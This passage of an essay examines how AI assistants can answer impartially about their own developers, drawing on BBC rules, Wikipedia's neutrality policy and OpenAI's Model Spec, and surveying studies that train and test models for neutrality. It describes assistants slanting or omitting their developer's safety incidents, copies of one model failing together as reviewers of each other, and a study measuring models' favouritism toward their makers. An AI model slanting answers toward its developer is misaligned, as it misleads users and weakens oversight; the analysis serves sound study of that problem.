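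The critics had interests too. *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis* (Barnett, 2025) describes a decades-long editorial war by the *Telegraph* against the BBC, whose free news competes with newspapers. Prescott told MPs that he was a friend of Robbie Gibb, a BBC board member who had been Prime Minister Theresa May's director of communications. These interests are good reasons to check the memo carefully, but they don't make the clip accurate, and anyone with the recording and a transcript could compare them.

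### Somebody else has to be able to step in

Broadcasters and Wikipedia both assume that a person with a conflict of interest is separate from the publication, so someone else can replace, overrule or correct them.

| Rule or case | Who has the interest | Who else can act | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 5.8 | A reporter or presenter | An editor, who can disclose the interest or reassign the story | A notice that the developer writes |
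| Rule 5.3 | A politician | Another newsreader | None |
| Wikipedia's guideline | An editor with an outside tie | Any editor without one | None inside the conversation |
| The *Panorama* dispute | The news division | The board, MPs and other news organisations | Outside sources |

A colleague with no stake in a story is of limited use without the authority to publish a correction. At the BBC, people outside the news division did step in, but the apology came more than a year after the broadcast. Grossman had raised the problem within about three months. He could report it to the committee, but the decision to correct the programme belonged to others, some of whom had approved of the edit.

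### Asking an assistant about its developer's safety record

Suppose an AI company has published reports on nine safety incidents, outsiders have documented four more, and a former employee alleges another, which the company denies. If a user asks the company's assistant whether the company has a good safety record, the assistant has to decide which incidents are serious, whether to mention the allegation, and how the record compares with those of rival companies.

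If training has given the model a habit of calling the company's incidents "minor", everyone who asks about them may read that word. A newspaper can replace a reporter who has a conflict of interest, but a user who opens a new conversation will get answers from the same model.

The developer could have a second copy of the model review each answer. Suppose the assistant omits the most serious incident in 30% of replies, and the reviewer would fail to notice such an omission in 30% of all replies. If their failures are unrelated, the omission gets through in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of replies. If they fail in exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 30%. In between, it is 9 + 21*r* per cent, where *r* is the correlation between their failures. Two copies with the same training will probably have a high *r*, because whatever led one to omit the incident will often lead the other to accept the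 omission. The review may therefore catch careless slips, but it is much less effective against a bias that both copies share.

The assistant could instead decline to answer, as a judge steps down from a case. But another judge then hears the case, whereas the user would get no answer, which would benefit a company with a poor record. The BBC's silence in November 2025 left its critics to explain what had happened, but almost no one would notice an assistant's silence in a private conversation.

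### What can stand in for a colleague

A fixed disclosure line can partly serve the purpose of Rule 5.8. It should be specific, such as "The company that made this assistant is the subject of this question", which gives the user a reason to check other sources as well. "This assistant may have biases" is true of every answer, so the user learns nothing from it. Ordinary software could add the line so that the model can't leave it out. People sometimes forget to disclose their interests. At the hearing on the BBC, the chair reminded MPs to declare theirs before asking questions, but one MP, Rupa Huq, remembered only partway through that she used to work there.

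The software would still have to detect which questions concern the developer, and a question about "the chatbot that leaked my files" might not mention the company. The line also doesn't change the answer below it, so it can substitute for a reporter's disclosure but not for giving the story to a different reporter.

Using another company's model is closer to assigning a different reporter. Other people trained it, and it has no obvious reason to protect the first company, but its developer competes with that company and may gain from a harsh answer. The *Telegraph* was in a similar position as a commercial rival of the BBC, and it was right that something was wrong with the clip. A rival's model is therefore useful for finding incidents that the first assistant left out, which the user can then check in an outside source, but it is a poor guide to how serious those incidents were.

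Agreement between the two developers' assistants is weak evidence on policy questions where both developers want the same answer. A second model is also less useful if one developer chooses the rival, words the question and summarises the reply, because that developer keeps most of the control it appears to give up.

Outside sources are the best of these substitutes, provided that an outsider also selects them. An assistant that writes its own verdict and adds five links has selected the sources itself. It would do better to start from an independent body's record of incidents, report every entry above a stated level of severity, and use that body's descriptions. The developer's response can follow, attributed to the company. This is close to Wikipedia's arrangement, because the company can supply its side but somebody else decides what belongs on the list.

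An independent record can include only what its keepers know. In the summer of 2025, the BBC's standards committee knew about the *Panorama* edit, but the public did not. An assistant searching outside sources for criticism of the programme would probably have found nothing about the splice, and could not have known that Grossman's findings existed. AI developers likewise learn of many of their systems' failures before anyone else does.

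For those failures, the missing colleague has to be a person inside the company. A developer could appoint a reviewer who publishes findings without approval from the executives responsible for the model. The assistant could then cite the reviewer's reports even when those executives disagree with them. The company would still pay the reviewer, as the BBC paid Grossman. But if he had been free to publish in January 2025, viewers could have learned about the edit ten months before a newspaper reported it.

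## What an assistant may say in its own voice

An assistant can disclose its developer's interest, rely on outside sources, and still slant an answer through its choice of words. The five principles about wording in Wikipedia's neutrality policy work well for an assistant's account of a dispute about AI, but they don't cover cases where a user asks for the assistant's opinion.

### Five principles and one slanted paragraph

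Suppose a parliament is debating a bill that would make AI developers pay for outside tests of their largest models before releasing them. The bill, the people and the figures are all invented. A user asks an assistant about the bill and gets this reply:

> The AI Testing Bill is a reckless attack on innovation. It will drive AI companies abroad. The government claims that the bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. Many people think existing law is enough, but activists keep whining for more.

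Wikipedia's editors must first avoid stating opinions as facts. "Reckless" expresses an opinion, so the assistant has to say who holds it. The claim that existing law is enough is also an opinion, and attributing it to "many people" is too vague. Wikipedia warns against such phrases because a reader can't tell which people they refer to, or how many. Even "most people think" needs support from at least one published survey. In this case, a poll found that about a third of adults think existing law is enough.

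> Dana Holt, who heads the developers' trade association, calls the AI Testing Bill a reckless attack on innovation. It will drive AI companies abroad. The government claims the bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. In a March poll, 34% of adults thought existing law was enough, but activists keep whining for more.

Wikipedia editors must also avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts, and they treat claims as opinions when reliable sources conflict. Economists currently disagree about whether companies will move abroad, although events could settle that question, unlike whether "reckless" is a fair description. The assistant therefore attributes the prediction and adds the opposing one.

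> Dana Holt, who heads the developers' trade association, calls the AI Testing Bill a reckless attack on innovation. Holt expects it to drive AI companies abroad, but the economist Mira Sen expects few to leave. The government claims that the bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. In a March poll, 34% of adults thought existing law was enough, but activists keep whining for more.

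The opposite mistake is to state a fact as an opinion. The revenue threshold is in the text of the bill and nobody disputes it, but "the government claims" makes it sound doubtful. Wikipedia's guidance is that "claim" can imply a lack of credibility and that "said" is a plainer choice. The assistant needs neither word here, because anyone can check the threshold in the bill.

> Dana Holt, who heads the developers' trade association, calls the AI Testing Bill a reckless attack on innovation. Holt expects it to drive AI companies abroad, but the economist Mira Sen expects few to leave. The bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. In a March poll, 34% of adults thought existing law was enough, but activists keep whining for more.

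A developer with a stake could benefit a good deal if its assistant presents established facts as opinions, because every sentence remains literally true. "Critics say the company's agent deleted customer records" is true even after the company has confirmed the deletion, but it suggests that somebody denies it. Verbs can mislead in the same way across a whole answer, if the company always "explains" while its critics always "claim".

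The fourth principle is to prefer nonjudgmental language, so the assistant must remove "whining". Holt's insult also remains, now with an attribution, but Wikipedia advises editors to summarise the arguments in a heated dispute instead of quoting the participants. The assistant therefore gives Holt's reason, and it names the activists and gives their reason too.

> Dana Holt, who heads the developers' trade association, opposes the AI Testing Bill because she thinks the tests would delay new products. Holt expects the bill to drive AI companies abroad, but the economist Mira Sen expects few to leave. The bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. In a March poll, 34% of adults thought existing law was enough. The consumer group Fair Models supports the bill because it wants people outside the companies to check the test results.

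Wikipedia balances its preference for nonjudgmental language against clarity, so an assistant that follows the same principle should avoid euphemisms. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records, the assistant should write "deleted", not "experienced an unexpected outcome". It can also use official names that contain praise. For example, it can call New York's RAISE Act by its full name, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, without agreeing that the law is responsible. Wikipedia uses the name "Boston Massacre" on the same basis.

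Finally, editors must show how prominent the opposing views are. The nine published studies in the example are not evenly divided, but the paragraph presents economists as evenly divided, with one person predicting that companies will leave and one predicting that they won't. The assistant introduced this fault when it added Sen to balance Holt. The paragraph should also include the other half of the poll, and Fair Models should move up beside Holt, because placement also affects prominence.

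> Dana Holt, who heads the developers' trade association, opposes the AI Testing Bill because she thinks the tests would delay new products. The consumer group Fair Models supports the bill because it wants people outside the companies to check the results. The bill covers only companies with annual revenue above £500 million. Of nine published studies, seven predict that few AI companies would move abroad because of it. The other two predict that many would, and Holt's association paid for one of those two. In a March poll, 34% of adults thought existing law was enough and 51% did not.

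The paragraph has grown from 44 words to 96 but still doesn't explain what the tests are or who would pay for them. The slanted version left that out, and the five changes didn't add it because each one only repairs an existing sentence. If the assistant's developer belongs to Holt's association, the reply should also disclose that.

Layout can also reintroduce slant. Wikipedia warns editors that moving one side's views into a separate section can make the main text look undisputed and the separated views look doubtful. An assistant that describes a developer's plan in four paragraphs and then adds a short list headed "Criticisms" creates the same impression, even if every item on the list is fair.

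### Questions an encyclopedia never gets

Wikipedia's editors choose neutral titles for their articles, but an assistant has to respond to questions as users word them, such as "Why is the government pushing this reckless bill?" It can explain the government's reasons without repeating "reckless" or scolding the user for writing it.

"What do you think?" is a harder question. A Wikipedia article has no first-person voice in which to answer it. An assistant could reply that it has no opinions, but this may mislead. If a researcher asked the model the same question a thousand times and it favoured the bill in 900 replies, the model would have a lean, whether or not anyone calls that an opinion. It is more accurate for the assistant to say, "I don't take sides on this bill, because the company that made me would have to pay for the tests." This also gives the user a reason.

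There is a reasonable case for an assistant giving its opinion when asked. People ask their doctors and friends for opinions, and an assistant that has just compared nine studies may be better informed than either. Refusing can also seem evasive. But one model may give its opinion to millions of people, far more than a friend would reach, and on a question about AI law those people can't tell how far the developer's interests shaped it.

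An assistant can answer part of the question without taking the developer's side or anyone else's. It can say in its own voice that the evidence from nine studies suggests few companies would leave, because the user can check that judgement. It should leave the user to decide whether safer models are worth a delay, because that is a judgement about values.

Users may press for a verdict, often by asking for one word. If the owner of a firm with £3 million in revenue asks whether the bill covers the firm, "No" is a complete answer. If the same person demands a yes or no on whether parliament should pass it, either answer would take a side on a law in which the assistant's developer has a stake. The assistant should decline to answer in one word and describe the main disagreement in a sentence or two.

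Advice is different, because the person asking has to do something. A neutral summary is little help to a member of parliament who asks how to vote. The assistant can instead give conditional advice, which supplies the facts and leaves the value judgments to the member. It can say that if the member's main worry is losing companies, most of the studies give little reason to oppose the bill, but if the main worry is how quickly new products come out, the member should find out how long the tests take. The assistant needs to choose these conditions carefully, because mentioning only economic worries would steer the member even without a recommendation.

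Some advice can affect the developer's own sales, such as whether to pay for the premium version or which company's model is best. Wikipedia editors can't state that someone is the best baseball player, but they can state that the player had the highest batting average in the major leagues in certain years. An assistant can likewise give prices and dated test results for the user's kind of work, including results where a rival did better.

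### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the models to assume an objective point of view by default. It said that on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally explain the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On a topic with several sides, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

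This is close to Wikipedia's due weight policy, though OpenAI did not say whose acceptance counts. The duty to find the strongest argument goes further than Wikipedia's policy, which has editors report the arguments that reliable sources make, strong or weak. That duty would help in discussions of AI policy, where a side's best-known advocate may not have its best argument.

OpenAI required its models to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong, whereas a Wikipedia article may only report that particular people have condemned genocide as evil. OpenAI's rule suits a conversation better, because someone who asks whether slavery should be legal and gets a survey of opinions might well conclude that the assistant is unsure. The same section of OpenAI's rules told models to answer plainly wherever there is no valid opposing view. A developer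 with a stake in the question could misapply this by deciding that nobody reasonable opposes its own policy.

OpenAI accepted either of two replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The model could say that it had no opinions and offer several perspectives, or it could call the topic complex, sketch both sides and ask for the user's view. If the user insisted on a verdict, the model was supposed to remind them that its response didn't necessarily reflect its developer's views. But in the sample reply, the model tosses an imaginary coin and answers yes without that reminder.

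Choosing by coin flip is honest because the user knows the answer is arbitrary, but it doesn't help anyone who wanted a reason. Reminding the user that the answer may not reflect the developer's view is a bigger problem on AI policy. If ChatGPT is pressed about a law and picks the side that OpenAI has lobbied for, that reminder would be misleading. ChatGPT should state OpenAI's view instead.

The sample answers also show how hard the five wording principles are to follow. The approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy attributes some arguments to "some proponents" and "opponents", without naming anyone, and leaves other arguments unattributed. It gives the two sides about equal space without indicating how economists or voters divide. A Wikipedia editor would reject it, but it would probably do no harm in a chat about tax.

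### Who could change the default

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and nobody can override a rule at the top level, called root. Objectivity was a user-level rule, so users and companies building products on OpenAI's models could override it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), only an explicit instruction can override it. A model shouldn't drift towards a user's politics because of hints in the conversation.

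The rule gave companies a lot of freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks what it believes. The approved reply begins with "No" and argues against affirmative action in the first person. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction, and noted only that its usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. A trade association could presumably have its chatbot oppose the AI Testing Bill in the same way, without the notice that Ofcom requires at the start of a personal view programme.

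OpenAI was stricter about its own product, ChatGPT. It promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity there through system messages, which are instructions it adds to a conversation. The promise is valuable because users normally can't see these messages. But it doesn't cover a slant that comes from training, or one that nobody intended, and either could affect answers about OpenAI just as much.

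### Questions about OpenAI itself

The October 2025 version included an example about OpenAI itself. If a user asked for a critique of OpenAI for not open-sourcing all its models, the model was supposed to write it, and OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation. This protection is more specific than anything in Ofcom's Code about a broadcaster's critics.

The approved critique is milder than another sample in the same section, though. For a user who wants an argument against tall buildings, the model writes in its own voice that cities should limit their height. In the critique of OpenAI, which is cut short, the model begins with the company's founding aim of benefiting humanity, perhaps to set up a charge of inconsistency. But it then only reports that the company's decision has "sparked criticism within the AI community", without naming the critics.

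The example also covers only a request for one side, so it doesn't show how to answer "Is OpenAI's safety record good?" or "Should governments restrict companies like OpenAI?" The examples in the section on objectivity concern dogs, taxes and other subjects in which OpenAI has no special stake. For questions about its maker, a model would have to apply the general rules, including a ban on steering users by selective emphasis or omission. That ban refers to the model pursuing an agenda "of its own" and, read literally, might not cover an agenda of OpenAI's.

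OpenAI listed three goals in the document's introduction, one of which was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the introduction is not a direct instruction to the model, but that it should help settle how to apply the rules when they are ambiguous. The rules could easily be ambiguous when a user asks about OpenAI's safety record. Taken literally, OpenAI's explanation could therefore make the company's reputation one of the considerations that decide how its model describes the company.

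OpenAI could fairly answer that its goals also include empowering users and preventing serious harm, and that its example requires the model to criticise OpenAI when asked. It has also promised to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue. The goal about reputation may mean only that models shouldn't defame people or break the law. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that this goal never justifies a kinder account of the company.

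OpenAI has said that everyone at the company can take part in writing the rules, and that legal, communications and global affairs staff are among those who weigh in. This is sensible for most of the document, but it could give the people who defend OpenAI and promote its policies a say in how its models discuss OpenAI and AI law.

### What changed on 29 October 2026

OpenAI kept revising the Model Spec after October 2025. By March 2026, it had principles for users under 18, and a broader update followed that October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

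In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found that the levels of authority are fundamentally the same and the list of absolute commitments is unchanged. OpenAI had described the promise about system messages as part of that list, so it presumably still applies.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on contested questions the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This could mean that the model may argue for a side the user has chosen, which OpenAI already allowed in 2025, or that it may give its own verdict, which would be a large change from "I don't have any opinions". Under the second reading, a user who asks ChatGPT whether to support a law on AI developers could get a yes or a no from a company that the law would regulate.

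Another new passage suggests caution about such verdicts. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". How to govern AI is such a question, so the passage offers some guidance on AI policy. It doesn't rule out taking a side, since a model could give its opinion openly and leave the decision to the user.

OpenAI also added guidance on how models should use memories and past chats. If ChatGPT remembers that a user dislikes regulation, it could give them a more hostile account of the AI Testing Bill. Two other rules should prevent this if objectivity has kept its old level of authority. A memory is not an explicit instruction to drop objectivity, and Constantin reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

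KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that most of the Model Spec's detailed style rules are gone and that style is to depend more on users' preferences. This is harmless when a user prefers short answers. But for a user who enjoys sarcasm, the model might again describe activists as "whining", unless it treats tone on a disputed subject as part of objectivity.

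For questions about OpenAI or AI policy, Constantin mentions only the general rule on contested questions. A short news report could easily leave out a more specific rule, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Mowshowitz's broader criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A question about OpenAI's conduct would be a good example of a hard case.

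### Does the text favour technical progress?

By Wikipedia's principles, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook stated a contested opinion as fact in at least one place. Under the heading "Be rationally optimistic", it told models to draw inspiration from the way progress and technology "have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". Many people would agree that technology has done more good than harm, but "consistently" leaves out the workers and places that lost by it. Few people would call a rulebook neutral if it told a model to remember how technology has consistently destroyed jobs.

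In OpenAI's defence, the passage was about tone. It told the model to avoid sugar-coating and cheerful spin, and its example was a user who wanted to get better at drawing faces. But the rule had no exception for conversations about technology policy, where general hopefulness about technology is one side of the argument. A model could follow the rule without saying anything false, by mentioning the jobs that earlier inventions created at the end of each answer about AI and jobs.

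A section called "Love humanity" instructed the model to show values in line with OpenAI's charter, which aims to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits everyone. Hardly anyone opposes that benefit, but the aim assumes that somebody will build such a system, and people who think nobody should build it disagree with that assumption.

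OpenAI removed "Love humanity" in October 2026. Mowshowitz regrets this, arguing that love for humanity isn't a matter of style. He doesn't consider there that the removal helps neutrality by taking out a link between the model's values and the company's mission. "Be rationally optimistic" was in the same chapter on style, and it may well have gone too, because OpenAI retired most of that chapter's detailed guidance.

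A developer could start by deleting slanted sentences from its rulebook, because they are easy to find and remove. Such a sentence doesn't prove that a model's answers are slanted, since models don't follow these documents perfectly, as OpenAI admits.

### Anthropic's approach, and the rules side by side

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October update, if anything, widened the difference.

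An emphasis on character might help with questions that no rule covers. It would also be harder for outsiders to check, because whether a fair-minded person would have written a reply is much less clear than whether the reply broke a rule against taking sides. The contrast between rules and character also doesn't settle whether Claude may give an opinion on AI regulation, or how it should discuss Anthropic. One fair-minded person might share an opinion when asked, and another might keep quiet because their employer has a stake in the issue.

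| Rules | Opinions in the speaker's own voice | Can the audience change the rule? | When the subject is the speaker's own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's Code | Presenters may give them if other views get an adequate hearing; providers may not | No | Providers may give opinions on programme services |
| Wikipedia's policy | None; articles attribute opinions | No | The usual policies apply |
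| Model Spec, October 2025 | Generally none on moral questions, except on fundamental human rights | Yes, by explicit instruction | Models must write critiques of OpenAI on request |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | The model can take a side when asked, as Constantin reports | Yes, for most rules | No specific rule reported |
| Claude's constitution | Unclear from its emphasis on character | Unclear | Unclear |

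Most of the assistants' rules are defaults that the user can change, which makes sense for a tool that people use privately. But on questions where the developer has a stake, no instruction from the user or anyone else should let the assistant present its developer's position as its own disinterested opinion. A user should still be able to ask for an essay on either side of the AI Testing Bill.

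## Training and testing a model against a neutrality rule

A developer can write a careful neutrality rule and still not know whether its model follows it. Since 2024, researchers have tested models on Wikipedia's policy, trained a model to follow a version of it, and used models to compare two encyclopedias. Most of these experiments test for neutral wording. Few test whether an answer includes the right views, and none reports how well a model balances an answer about AI policy.

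### Finding and repairing slanted sentences

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 on GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium. Each model had to label 300 sentences as biased or neutral. Wikipedia's editors had flagged half of the sentences as biased, and the other half were the editors' corrected versions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models averaged 58%, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 64%.

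Adding the text of Wikipedia's policy to the instructions made no significant difference. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many of them neutral. Strong words often misled the models. For example, models marked a sentence as biased when it accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A developer that used such a checker in training would discourage its model from reporting harsh criticism, including criticism of the developer.

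GPT-4 did better when the researchers told it that a sentence was biased and asked for a rewrite. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed too. It also added more words than it removed, whereas the editors mostly deleted. For example, an editor deleted "noted" from a caption about a photographer, while one of GPT-4's versions replaced it with the no more neutral "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

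The researchers then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 members of the public without saying who had written them. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral in about 70% of cases. They also tended to find it more fluent, and since GPT-4 had tidied the grammar, they may have been rewarding polish. A company that tests neutrality by asking users which answer sounds fairer runs the same risk.

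Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) described similar problems with tone, saying that models often break the neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional. Johnson and colleagues report that models trained specially on editors' past decisions are much better at spotting slant in Wikipedia articles. They warn against using these models to compare Wikipedia with other texts, because the scores may reflect a difference in style. That warning applies to an assistant's replies, which are chattier than Wikipedia articles.

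### Giving the model the rule that applies

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is about 15,000 words long, and only a few of its rules matter for any one sentence. The usual way to find them is to search for passages that resemble the sentence. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", this search finds advice on describing political movements but misses the rule on attributing disputed descriptions.

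Sun, Xu and Li tried another method in *Beyond Similarity* (May 2026). They had a model break the policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. A model then checked whether the sentence met each rule's condition, one rule at a time. The rewriting model received only the actions of the rules that applied.

They tested this on 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors bring neutrality disputes. The table gives the share of sentences that the rewrite fixed.

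| What the rewriting model received | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy text | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Passages resembling the sentence, best setting | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

Supplying some of the policy made a large difference. The advantage of selecting the applicable rules over supplying all of them is much less certain, because the gain was five sentences for DeepSeek-V4 and two for Qwen3. DeepSeek-V4 also preserved the original facts less well with the selected rules, scoring 4.13 out of 5 compared with 4.70 without the policy. These scores came from a model, but two people checked 40 cases and ranked the main methods in the same order.

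Policy text helped these newer models repair bias, although it hadn't helped the 2024 models detect it. The two results don't conflict, because both the task and the models had changed. A developer could use the method to apply a rule about its own interests. The condition could be "the developer has a stake in this question," and the action could be "attribute the developer's opinion and disclose the connection."

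These tests use single sentences, however, so they measure tone and not due weight.

### Training neutrality with a reward

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google went further and changed the model itself. Their 2025 paper, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used a method in which a model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring model, called a reward model, has to learn from people what a good answer looks like.

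Four writers read Wikipedia's neutrality policy and wrote 300 answers to questions on 89 controversial topics, some neutral and some deliberately one-sided, criticising one another's drafts. Fourteen annotators rated the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five rating each one, and an average of 3 or more counted as neutral. One answer about lowering the American drinking age, a rant about being old enough to die for one's country, scored 0. Another gave two main points of view with the reasons for each and scored 4.

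The paper adapts Wikipedia's neutrality policy. It limits answers to one or two paragraphs, which means leaving things out. It also gives scientific studies and widespread moral positions equal standing, to help readers understand people they disagree with. To avoid false balance, it excludes topics on which scientists agree. The model was therefore trained only on questions that deserve several sides, and it might also give several sides to a question that has one good answer.

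The researchers first trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, to imitate the 132 best answers. Then they trained the reward model to predict the human ratings of all 300. Finally they had PaLM 2 write answers and trained it on the reward model's scores. At each stage they trained only a small set of added parameters, to keep the model from memorising such a small dataset.

They tested the result with 1,190 new questions, a quarter of them on 30 topics that the training had not covered. Another Google model, Gemini 1.5, judged the answers. All three versions in the table also had an instruction to write neutrally.

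| Version of PaLM 2 | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Avoids oversimplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80% | 35% | 42% |
| After imitating the best answers | 97% | 60% | 69% |
| After practising with the reward model as well | 99% | 85% | 91% |

The final model did as well on new topics as on familiar ones. Imitation was essential. When the researchers skipped it, only about 84% of answers were neutral, a smaller share than from having PaLM 2 answer each question ten times and keeping the answer the reward model scored highest.

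The rise from 97% to 99% is hard to interpret because Gemini's verdicts matched the human labels on only 95% of the original answers. The improvement in detail is much larger, but the test measured only whether details were present, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model still invents facts.

Gemini was also given only the question and the answer. Its instructions defined neutrality by the views that reliable sources have published, but it had no sources to compare the answer with. It could assess whether an answer sounded balanced, but to check whether the answer reflected published views, it had to rely on what it had learned in training. The researchers state that they did not address where the views should come from.

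Some test questions asked for only one side, such as "I oppose this; can you give me some arguments against it?", but a two-sided answer still counted as a success. When asked for arguments against online anonymity, the version trained only to imitate good answers also gave arguments for it, which a student preparing to argue one side of a debate would consider a failure.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

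Fisher and colleagues think that no training method can make a model fully neutral. They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political too, and that saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Models also learn from biased people, and a model that is neutral on average may still give an individual user a slanted reply. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

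| Applies to | Technique | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One reply | Avoidance | It gives related information instead | The choice of information can hint at a view |
| One reply | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views may look strong |
| One reply | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The label doesn't remove the bias |
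| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Less room for personal needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users may still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different biases | Contradictory answers, and unsafe models may spread |

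Their argument shows that no one can promise perfect neutrality, but due impartiality doesn't require it. The list is more useful for showing that "neutral" can mean incompatible things. For example, a model can't both treat every user alike and mirror each user's politics.

One proposal for system transparency is a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings along several dimensions and where those leanings came from. A developer could also use the label to state its own positions on AI law.

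They also tested their categories on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour they had chosen as desirable, presenting several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while R1 took a side on about 21%. But GPT-4o had also labelled the answers, including its own. In a check of 15 answers from each set of questions, the agreement rate was only 75%.

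### Four models compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia

In a larger audit, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government. A panel of four models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated every article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

The judges found bias in 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia ones. Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, also rated Wikipedia as more neutral than Grokipedia, but only slightly. It classified 70% of Wikipedia's articles as neutral and 66% of Grokipedia's. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' descriptions of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and more critical of those from parties that support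 gay rights. Wikipedia's articles slightly favoured socially liberal politicians.

The judges' definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which could have given Wikipedia an advantage. To check, Vlahos and colleagues had the judges re-rate 100 pairs of articles without the definition. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and 94% kept the same direction (in favour, against or neutral). They conclude that the definition did not unfairly favour Wikipedia.

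The check is reassuring, but agreement rates alone can't show whether the definition accounts for Wikipedia's lead in neutral ratings. The check produced 800 ratings, 400 for each encyclopedia, and about 50 changed direction. If all 50 were Wikipedia articles losing a neutral rating, Wikipedia's neutral rate would fall by 12.5 percentage points, more than its average lead of 9 points in the main audit. The changes were probably spread more evenly. Comparing Wikipedia's lead with and without the definition would answer the question directly.

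Even without the definition in their instructions, the judges may associate neutral writing with Wikipedia's style, because language models generally learn from a lot of Wikipedia text. Human ratings could help test this, but the audit had none.

The apparent amount of bias depended heavily on which model judged the articles. Claude classified 25% of all the articles as neutral and DeepSeek classified 87% as neutral, so a publisher could get a more favorable audit by using DeepSeek as the judge.

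### Journalists judge the assistants

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study.

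The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major factual errors affected 20%. The journalists also checked whether an assistant separated fact from opinion and avoided editorialising. But the 45% combines these faults with wrong dates and missing sources, so it doesn't measure partiality. The toolkit's list of failures includes several that a neutrality test should cover, such as an over-confident tone, refusals to answer legitimate news questions, and answers changed to please the person asking.

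The journalists also had a stake in the ratings, because AI assistants compete with their employers for an audience. When the EBU (2025) announced the results, it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The ratings still deserve consideration, but judges from outside the news business would make them more convincing. The results also describe the assistants only as they were in mid-2025. The EBU had built on a BBC study from February of that year and said it was looking for a way to repeat the research regularly.

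### How models answer questions about their own developer

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models scored how favourable each reply was.

Comparing raw scores would be unfair because some companies have worse scandals and some models are more favorable to every company. The researchers therefore estimated how much a company's models favored that company after adjusting for differences between models and between stories. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's models score 0.50 on stories about the company and 0.45 on stories about others, while other companies' models score 0.40 and 0.45 on the same two groups. The company's partiality is then roughly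 (0.50 − 0.45) − (0.40 − 0.45), or 0.10.

The researchers registered this plan before running the experiment, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. xAI's models had the highest partiality, at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082, Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

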